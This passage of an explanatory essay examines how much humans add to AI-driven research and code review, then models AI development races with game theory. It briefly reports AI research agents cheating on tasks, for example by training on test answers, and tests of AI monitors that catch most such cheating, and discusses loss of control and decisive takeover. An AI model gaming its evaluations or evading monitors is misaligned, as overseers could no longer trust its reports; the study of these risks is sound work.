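Keeping her may still be worthwhile if she improves the work. If she does a share *h* of each job and machines do the rest *s* times faster, dropping her makes the laboratory 1 + *hs*/(1 − *h*) times as fast. Keeping her produces more good results only if she raises the success rate by a larger factor. In the study by Liu and colleagues, approval at every stage raised the number of passing papers from two in ten to five in ten, a factor of 2.5. Suppose she raises the success rate by the same factor and does one hour of what was a ten-hour job. When machines are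 ten times faster, dropping her makes the laboratory 2.1 times as fast, so keeping her still produces slightly more good results. When they are a hundred times faster, dropping her makes it 12 times as fast, so keeping her produces fewer. If machines were a thousand times faster, she would have to do her part in under a minute to be worth keeping.

This comparison assumes that failed projects cost nothing and do no harm. If each run ties up expensive chips, the laboratory can do only a limited number, and a person who gets 2.5 times as many good results from them is worth waiting for, however fast the machine is. Failures can also do harm, so a hospital would not be better off giving twelve times as many treatments if most of them were wrong.

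### When people improve the result

People do not reliably improve what a machine produces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but it did 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

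The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The team beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research group found both patterns with AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it don't.

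In more than 95 per cent of the systems examined, a person made the final decision. Supporters of the human-centred path usually want this arrangement, but these results suggest that it can become a handicap simply because the AI improves. Somebody might gladly give up four points of accuracy to stay in charge. But if half the hotel reviews were fake, a person who judges them correctly 55 per cent of the time does little better than guessing. That person can still overrule the AI, which may be valuable, but has little basis for deciding when to do so.

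The kind of task also made a statistically significant difference. Teams lost 0.27 on tasks where they chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results, though, and the true gain could be zero. Creative work may suit teams because it mixes a few inspired choices with a lot of routine filling in, and each side can do the part it is good at.

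Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference, which weakens the hope that explanations will make approval meaningful. Dividing the work in advance might help more, but it was tested in only three experiments, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to rely on.

The experiments all appeared by June 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then, so AI alone probably now outperforms people on many more tasks. But the studies had to leave out any task that people or AI could not do alone, and working together may help most on those tasks.

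### What happened to chess teams

Chess players have tested human-computer teams for longer than almost anyone. In "freestyle" tournaments, players could use any computer help they liked. According to doc.surf's *Advanced chess*, an amateur who was expert in chess software won an early event, though many people had expected grandmasters to win. Knowing how to use the programs could evidently matter more than being very good at chess.

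*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger program from 2013 to compare the play of human-computer teams in the eight largest freestyle tournaments, held from 2005 to 2008, with that of programs alone in the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 program's moves. But the programs playing alone did slightly better on both measures of how serious the mistakes were. Even in the period people remember as the best for human-computer chess, the teams' lead depended on the measure.

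In centaur chess, the person's main contribution was often to decide which program to trust when two disagreed. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), programs later became so strong that this stopped being worthwhile. The choice mattered again when new programs appeared that worked on quite different principles, but by then another program made it.

People may still add something in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Participants in the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* disagree. One quotes Jon Edwards, a world champion, who thinks planning is key and that computers do it badly. In one game he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to push a pawn one square, which he says no computer would have found, but he didn't win that game. His only two wins in the final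 came when one opponent entered the wrong move and another left the tournament. Another participant suggests a better test, which is to play his set-up against an unmodified program operated by a novice.

Even if Edwards is right, his advantage takes days of thought. It can work in a game that allows days for each move, but it would be useless against a rival who moves every second.

### Building AI together

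Chess has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. Researchers have to decide which problems matter and what would count as solving them, so people might remain useful in research for longer than they have in chess. Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's FAIR laboratory, make this case for AI research in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They argue that developers should build AI to do research with people rather than to improve itself without them, and claim that this approach, which they call co-improvement, is both faster and safer.

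Weston and Foerster think the human-centred path is faster because people and AI currently excel at different things. Major advances in AI have usually combined new data with a new method, as when researchers trained the AlexNet image classifier on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. Finding such combinations took a lot of human effort and many dead ends, so anything that makes researchers better at searching should bring the next advance sooner. They also point out that AI became good at coding after developers put a lot of work into it, and they expect AI to become good at collaboration if developers work on that too.

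Supporters of the human-centred path think it is safer because people can steer the research at each step. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might interpret the goal in a way that ignores what people need.

Their paper is a position paper with no experiment. It also accepts that AI will eventually surpass people at every task, so its claim about speed holds only for a limited time. A laboratory has a selfish reason to keep people involved only as long as they contribute something the AI lacks. After that, keeping them slows the research, and the laboratory has to care enough about safety to accept the delay.

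Weston and a larger group have since tested part of the idea in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They had an AI agent design benchmarks, which are sets of test problems for other AI systems. A good benchmark is hard but fair, so the researchers wanted the tested systems to score low, and they used five AI judges to reject broken or impossible problems. The agent revised each benchmark over ten rounds. Sometimes it worked alone, sometimes a person gave it a one-sentence aim, and sometimes a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material.

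The table gives the scores for a benchmark about whether researchers had really answered a reviewer's criticism of their paper. The agent that worked alone chose its own subject, so its row is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Human direction | Muse Spark (also the designer) | Nemotron (not used in the design) | Claude Opus 5 (not used in the design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 98 |
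| One sentence | 84 | 81 | 83 |
| Detailed specification and chosen sources | 44 | 39 | 66 |

Brief direction barely helped with two of the three systems, but detailed direction made the benchmark much harder for all of them. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, Claude Opus 5's score fell only from 91 with brief direction to 84 with detailed direction.

In a third test, the agent had stopped making progress after five rounds. The researchers copied the project and gave the agent three instructions for one copy, such as to build the problems from complete files instead of excerpts. Nemotron scored 49 on that version and 84 on the version without help. Three instructions are a tiny part of a long project, so this is good evidence that a person can add a lot while doing very little of the work.

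The evidence is limited. The agent worked entirely alone only once, each benchmark had ten problems, and the detailed condition combined a person's advice with better source material, so the results don't show which of the two made the difference. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

They also tested whether AI could take over some of the checking. AI research agents sometimes cheat by raising their score without doing the task, for example by training on the test answers. The researchers collected 169 records of agents cheating, most of which they made by inserting cheating into records of honest work. A typical record had more than a million characters and 264 commands, one of which was a cheat. A person would need about twelve hours to read that much ordinary prose. The best of eight AI monitors found about 73 per cent of the cheating commands in an average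 record, and about 30 per cent of the commands it flagged were not cheating.

A person who read only the flagged commands would save nearly all of those twelve hours but would miss about a quarter of the cheating. Every record in the test contained cheating, so the test couldn't measure how often the monitors would wrongly flag an honest agent.

Finally, they tried to train AI systems to work better with people. They turned coding problems that had automatic tests into conversations in which a simulated user, based on records of real programmers, revealed the requirements gradually, changed some of them and complained about errors. They kept a conversation only if a weak model usually failed the problem and a strong one usually solved it. They rewarded the model being trained when its final code passed the original tests.

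Training on conversations raised the larger model's score on a set of conversational problems from 37 to 51 per cent. Training on the same original problems without the conversations raised it only to 38 per cent. The model's score on ordinary problems, which give all the requirements at once, stayed at 61 per cent. On tasks taken from real programming sessions, its score rose from 35 to 39 per cent.

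So collaboration seems to be a skill that developers can train separately, as Weston and Foerster expected. But the simulated user in those programming sessions had to correct the models more after the training. The correction score rose from 2.9 to 3.4 for the larger model and from 3.8 to 6.6 for the smaller one. The trained models solved more problems but took more of the user's effort, and it would take an experiment with real people to show whether they found that worthwhile.

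Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that developers will take this path. In *Import AI 437*, Clark (2025) calls co-improvement a sensible goal but asks whether its supporters are "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and answers "Perhaps". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that in 2026 he put the chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor without human involvement at 30 per cent by 2027 and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028. He relies mainly on benchmark trends, which are better evidence about well-defined tasks than about choosing what to research. If detailed human direction keeps helping as much as it did in the benchmark experiment, laboratories will have a reason to keep people involved even when they no longer have to.

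### What the laboratories report

Outsiders mostly can't check the figures that the companies closest to automating research publish about themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Human direction could slow a system a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much of the task's time it takes. If a person steps in for two minutes during an eight-hour task, her work takes 0.4 per cent of the time, and faster machines could still make the whole task run up to 240 times as fast. If she steps in for an hour, the task could run at most eight times as fast.

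OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

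Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. As its AI model Claude writes more of the company's code, people's ability to review that code has become the main constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is heading for a future in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would leave people very little time to set the direction. For each person to produce a hundred times as much, people could do at most 1 per cent of the work that they would once have done themselves. For a thousand times as much, they could do at most 0.1 per cent, or 36 seconds of a ten-hour job.

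### Who reads the code

Better evidence on code review comes from a mid-sized software company that let outside researchers study its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI, and the company put no limit on what they could spend on AI tools. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month instead of 21. The researchers attribute only a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI use itself, because other things changed at the company too.

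The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

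Reviewers were as thorough as before on a small number of changes, while AI output grew. On these figures, the number of changes that no human had reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers also spent about 20 per cent longer on AI-written pull requests than on others of similar size. The company could not make its reviewers faster, so it kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

Surprisingly, quality hardly seemed to suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the reviews the company dropped had never caught much, or the AI reviewers caught the same problems. But these measures would miss a security hole that nobody finds for three years, and He and colleagues warn that they can also miss other defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

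Human reviewers are also writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code in public AI research projects, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined between 54,000 and 162,000 changes per quarter. Comments declined even where there was no sign that AI had written the code. AI-written changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review. That gap disappeared when the study weighted its results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for most of the gap.

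Programmers disagree about how much people should review code written with AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to getting any benefit from AI, and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code. Others propose that people review only selected concerns. The arithmetic supports this option, provided that somebody chooses those concerns well.

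### What is left for people

AI is taking over the routine parts of research fastest. In one benchmark, AI systems try to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later.

Choosing what to do next has been harder to automate, but that may be changing as well. According to gentic.news, Anthropic tested whether its models or humans picked the better next step in research sessions. Its best model chose better than the human 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is a second-hand account of a company's test of its own product, so it deserves some caution.

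If it is right, the person still had the better idea in up to 36 per cent of cases, and a laboratory would do best to follow her only in those cases. But Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people who are worse at a task overall are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine. In chess, another program eventually took over the job of deciding when to overrule the machine. People could therefore stop being useful as decision-makers while they still had plenty of good ideas.

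The decline is uneven. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised developers' output by about 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, where the real effect could be zero. A participant in the correspondence chess discussion says that many important decisions, such as whom to hire or how to design a mass-produced product, gain little from speed. It takes months or years to learn whether such a decision was right, so a company loses almost nothing by thinking about it for a week.

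People also still have to decide which problems are worth solving. Li and colleagues call this a judgement that "we do not yet know how to delegate", and their experiment suggests that it takes expertise, since a detailed specification helped far more than a single sentence. This involvement slows the work very little because it happens once, at the start. But the people who can write a good specification mostly learned how by doing the work that machines now do, and He and colleagues cite research suggesting that long-term reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to judge it. A laboratory that wants good direction from people in ten years may have to let some of them work slowly now.

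## When rivalry makes caution a losing choice

Two close rivals may both hurry, even if both would prefer not to, because each fears that its caution would only let the other win. Whether they hurry depends largely on how dangerous haste is and how bad losing would be, as a small game with invented numbers shows.

### Two laboratories, two speeds

Suppose two laboratories are trying to build the same powerful AI system. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to go fast or slow. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and *L* to the loser, where *L* is less than 1. A disaster is worth 0 to both. A fast winner causes a disaster with probability *p*, and a slow winner never does. Laboratories going at the same speed have equal chances of winning, but one that goes fast alone always wins. On average, a laboratory can expect:

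| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Go slow** | (1 + *L*)/2 | (1 − *p*)*L* |
| **Go fast** | 1 − *p* | (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*)/2 |

If the rival goes fast, slowing down doesn't make anyone safer, because the rival wins and the risk of disaster is still *p*. Going fast gives the laboratory an even chance of winning. Both going fast is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

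If the rival goes slow, going slow too is at least as good as going fast when

(1 + *L*)/2 ≥ 1 − *p*, which means *p* ≥ (1 − *L*)/2.

Above that threshold, mutual caution is also an equilibrium. The threshold is 0.3 when *L*, the value of losing, is 0.4. It rises to 0.5 if losing is as bad as a disaster, and falls to 0.1 if losing is worth 0.8. Laboratories that don't much mind losing can therefore both stay cautious at a fairly low risk of disaster, while bitter rivals will take the risk even when the chance of disaster is almost 50%.

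With *L* at 0.4, two values of *p* on either side of the threshold give quite different games:

| | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0.70 each | 0.70 each |
| One fast, one slow | fast 0.80, slow 0.32 | fast 0.60, slow 0.24 |
| Both fast | 0.56 each | 0.42 each |

When *p* is 0.2, the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, like the two civilisations racing for stars. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 0.56 instead of the 0.70 they would get if both went slowly. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* says that people who argue "if we don't build it, they will" are usually describing this game, but it disputes that the game fits the AI race.

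When *p* is 0.4, the laboratories are in a stag hunt, a game named after a story about two hunters. Either can catch a hare alone, but they can catch a stag only together. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Similarly, each laboratory wants to go slow if it expects the other to, and fast if it doesn't.

The stag hunt is more hopeful because nobody gains by betraying a careful rival. But each side still needs a good deal of trust. Going slow is the better bet only if the chance that the rival also goes slow is at least

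(1 − *L*)(1 − *p*) / ((1 + *L*)*p*).

That is 64 per cent when *p* is 0.4, and 29 per cent when *p* is 0.6. So two laboratories that both know haste has a 40 per cent chance of disaster could still race if each thinks the other is only slightly more likely than not to hold back.

### Racing to the precipice

Real developers differ in capability and can choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model with both features. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

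Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so the *L* of 0.4 above corresponds to an enmity of 0.6. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When *μ* is small, even a weak team can win by skipping them. The table applies the paper's formulas with *μ* at 2, so the largest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as skipping all precautions.

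| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because a team that hates losing will accept more danger to avoid it. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, because each team becomes less likely to win. If five teams are equally careful and nobody knows who is ahead, each has a one-in-five chance. Cutting safety does harm only if the team that cuts it wins, so a team that will probably lose has less reason to be careful.

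Knowing how close the race is can make the leading team less safe. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team must accept a safety level lower than *s* − Δ, so its attempt is worth at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, where *e* is the enmity between them. The second team therefore gives up only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.3 to deter the second team, even though it is already ahead. That means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that can't see how close the race is have less reason to reduce their safety in this way.

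Adding teams can sometimes make a race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When skill matters much more than haste (*μ* = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five. Breaking up a large developer could therefore make such a race safer, though merging developers is usually the safer choice in this model.

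### When disaster is worse than defeat

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is no worse than the worst defeat, but most people would probably rather live under a rival's AI than die. If a disaster is worth −*C* instead of 0, the threshold in the two-laboratory game becomes (1 − *L*)/(2(1 + *C*)). With *L* at 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.15 when *C* is 1, and to 0.05 when *C* is 5.

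Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make a similar change in a model of two states that either race or pause. They assume that a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A pausing state may still win, with a probability that depends on how far ahead it is and how uncertain the technology is. If the states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty, their formulas give three results:

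- Both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, where a safe win is worth 1.
- They are in a stag hunt if *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9.
- Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above about 8.9.

In the last case, the two states no longer both rush, because one that pauses alone still wins 18 per cent of the time. In the two-laboratory game, a player that pauses alone never wins, so it gains nothing from caution. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then has less effect on who wins.

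When one state is ahead, the two may behave differently. Suppose racing adds 0.15 to a state's position, one state leads by 0.2 and *C* is 2. The leader pauses even if the other races, because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning. The other state races, because it would probably lose otherwise. The leader can therefore pause while the follower races, even when both put the same value on avoiding disaster.

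People seem to behave like this too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. But participants in an experiment risk much less than a government does, so this is better evidence of the temptation to develop unsafely than of whether a government would give in to it.

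### Spending safety on speed

Safety improvements can tempt competing companies, as well as the selfish actors described earlier, to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies choose between safer AI systems and more capable ones. Suppose a company accepts a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and a discovery then halves the risk at every level of performance. The company could keep its present system and run a 5 per cent risk, but competition gives it a reason to build a more capable system that brings the risk back to 10 per cent.

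Companies may respond to safer technology by taking more risks, just as people may drive faster when they wear seatbelts. This is called risk compensation. It usually removes only part of the benefit, but competition between companies can remove all of it. However, a company already working at the limit of what it can build can't easily turn extra safety into performance, so the risk falls. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless. If they are already fairly careful, only a large improvement is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety discovery could even increase the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions unlikely to hold in practice.

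A safety improvement can more easily increase the risk of disaster in the two-laboratory game. Suppose the laboratories trust each other and both go slow because *p* is 0.4. A discovery then reduces *p* to 0.2. They are now in a prisoner's dilemma, so both go fast, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 20 per cent. If they had already been racing, the same discovery would have halved the risk. If the discovery had reduced *p* to 0.01, they would still have raced, but each would have had an expected payoff of 0.693, almost as much as the 0.70 from mutual caution. So a modest safety improvement could be harmful if it tempts careful developers to start racing, while a very large one makes the race fairly harmless.

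Helping the more careful developer doesn't always make AI safer either. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. The full paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably promote safety when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

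### The Manhattan trap

People who want the United States to race usually think that losing to China would be intolerable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind this view are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over every other, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then describe three dangers that a race would bring.

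One risk is war. Like Aguirre, they think a nuclear power might attack a rival that was about to win, because the rival's AI could make its deterrent useless. The nuclear power wouldn't attack if it didn't foresee this threat, but then it wouldn't be racing either. Secrecy could also prevent an attack, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. A state might hold back because it expected to win, but only in a race so close that nobody had time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

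A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat every other army would be an equal threat to its owner. It would also have to improve quickly, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene, and that would leave little time to develop new ways to control it.

Finally, the winner might lose its political freedom, even if it was a democracy that raced to protect itself from authoritarian rule. The few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier.

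Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. They therefore say that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the two laboratories facing a 40 per cent risk needed 64 per cent confidence, so how imperfect the checks can be depends heavily on how much worse a race would be than mutual restraint.

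In the two-laboratory game, their assumptions don't clearly rule out racing. They treat being at a rival's mercy as being as bad as extinction, which sets *L* to 0 and raises the threshold to 0.5. If war, loss of control and the end of democracy each had a 20 per cent chance of ruining a state's attempt, the total risk would be about 49 per cent. That is a terrible gamble, but it is just below the threshold, so each state would still take it if its rival went slowly.

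Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger if restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, since then nobody loses. Suppose that keeping the present balance of power is worth *V* to each state. Each will hold back if it expects the other to and the danger *p* is at least 1 − *V*. A state that mainly wants security might value the present at 0.95, so a 5 per cent danger would be enough to make it hold back. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security more than expansion, so this is probably the fairest reading of their argument. But they also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". A state that valued the present at only 0.6 because it wanted superiority would race unless the danger was at least 40 per cent.

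### When one side isn't worried

Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely loss of control is. Rational states could disagree about it because nobody has built a superintelligence and the evidence is indirect.

Suppose Laboratory A thinks *p* is 0.1 and Laboratory B thinks it is 0.5, with *L* at 0.4. Laboratory A will go fast whatever its rival does. Laboratory B knows this, and can expect 0.20 if it goes slow and 0.35 if it goes fast. So A's lower estimate of the risk leads B to go fast too, even though B thinks there is an even chance of disaster and would have got 0.70 if both had gone slow.

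Two laboratories may race because they wrongly believe they disagree. If both think *p* is 0.4, but each sees more than a 36 per cent chance that the other isn't worried and will go fast, both will race. Knowing each other's opinions would help, and a worried laboratory has a selfish reason to give its rival good evidence of the danger. Sharing evidence works only if the rival believes it and doesn't suspect a trick to slow it down.

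A state that fears superintelligence can still decide to build it. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Waiting would be better only if it reduced the chance of China building to below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman think American restraint could do this, because a rational China would have less reason to build. People who expect China to go ahead regardless will conclude from the same figures that the United States should build.

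### More players and more time

All of these games leave out things that could make restraint harder or easier. With *n* laboratories instead of two, each has a smaller chance of winning a slow race, so the threshold for mutual caution rises to (1 − *L*)(*n* − 1)/*n*. When *L* is 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 for three laboratories and 0.54 for ten. It is also harder to trust that every rival will go slow. If four rivals decide independently and each is 90 per cent likely to go slow, the chance that all four will is only 66 per cent.

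The incentive to be careful also depends on who would suffer from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that a careless developer bears the whole risk, so a careful one can hope that its rival will ruin itself. When everybody shares the risk, each developer ignores the part that falls on others.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to separate this effect from the attraction of winning. It models three companies going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The shared limit on research that is best for them as a group would extend this to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the contrast comes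 from the model.

At the racing pace, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly risks, by 0.083. A company that ignored the prize and counted only its own third of the danger would accept the delay for a cut as small as 0.0075, so the desire to win has to explain the difference. Gan calculates how strong that desire would have to be to produce the racing pace he assumed, but he does not measure it. He also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

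Time can make restraint easier, because a player who sees a rival speed up can respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. The result depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which racing brings disaster:

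- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint by both firms is not.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, only restraint is.

In these equilibria, firms respond only to the current position. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example between these cutoffs, a leader who slows down until a racing rival catches up earns about 1.5 per cent less than one who keeps racing, so even a small loss can deter a leader from slowing down. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because it avoids some danger and can speed up again later. In the two-laboratory game, where each side chooses only once, it is always possible that both will race.

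This only works well if the firms can see each other's progress. If a firm can hide its most capable system for a year, it can race for that year while its rival keeps to the agreed speed. With *g* at 0.5, it would gain half a year's worth of progress before the other noticed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance makes a race safer. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't punish a rival they learn is speeding up. Gan adds that if companies published all their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that suited them as a group. Knowing exactly how close a rival is may therefore make a single race more dangerous, but help firms that can still adjust their pace.

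Most of these models also treat a country or company as one person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians play a separate game to stay in power, which may reward short-term decisions that are bad for their country. Suppose a country's citizens value a rival's safe win at 0.8, because they would get most of the new medicines anyway, while their leader values it at 0, because he would lose his position. The citizens would want him to match a careful rival's pace if the risk of disaster was above 10 per cent, but he would do so only if it was above 50 per cent. He may also want to race because he would hold the concentrated power that Katzke and Futerman fear.

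## Whether a lead becomes domination

A slower country can live beside a richer and more advanced rival, as Iceland does, so long as the rival can't use its lead to rule over it. If a two-year lead only means that the faster party gets new medicines two years earlier, people who keep humans in charge lose only a little by going slower. But if the lead lets the faster party disarm everyone else in an afternoon, they can no longer choose any path for themselves.

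A lead of the second kind is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one party to impose its will on all others. The superiority required depends on what the others have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to stay safe from every attack, including future ones. A state with a few hundred nuclear missiles can destroy many cities without being able to govern any of them.

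A party that fully used such an advantage would create a singleton, Bostrom's (2006) term in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. But the party might hold back. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, suggests that a project with an aligned AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects instead of taking over. The slower parties would then still govern themselves, but only because the leader allowed it.

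### When spending more helps the defender

How large a lead a conqueror needs depends on the offence-defence balance, the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending. If an invader has to spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1, and a rival with twice the defender's budget can't win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that people also use the phrase for the amount of damage or the temptation to attack, and that defence has historically had the advantage in general military affairs.

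A single ratio can mislead, because the balance can shift as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, write the expected success of an attack as *F*(*A*, *D*), where *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* the defender's. They ask what happens to *F* when both investments grow in proportion. A wall along half a border gives little protection, because the attacker can walk round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but gives far more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in the Second World War. If both countries had spent twice as much, France would plausibly have done better.

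Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks. Extra spending favours the attacker at first, when there are gaps to exploit, and the defender once few gaps are left. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 bugs, and the attacker and the developer search for them independently and find the same share. The attacker can use only the bugs it found that the developer missed.

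| Share of bugs each side finds | Bugs the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

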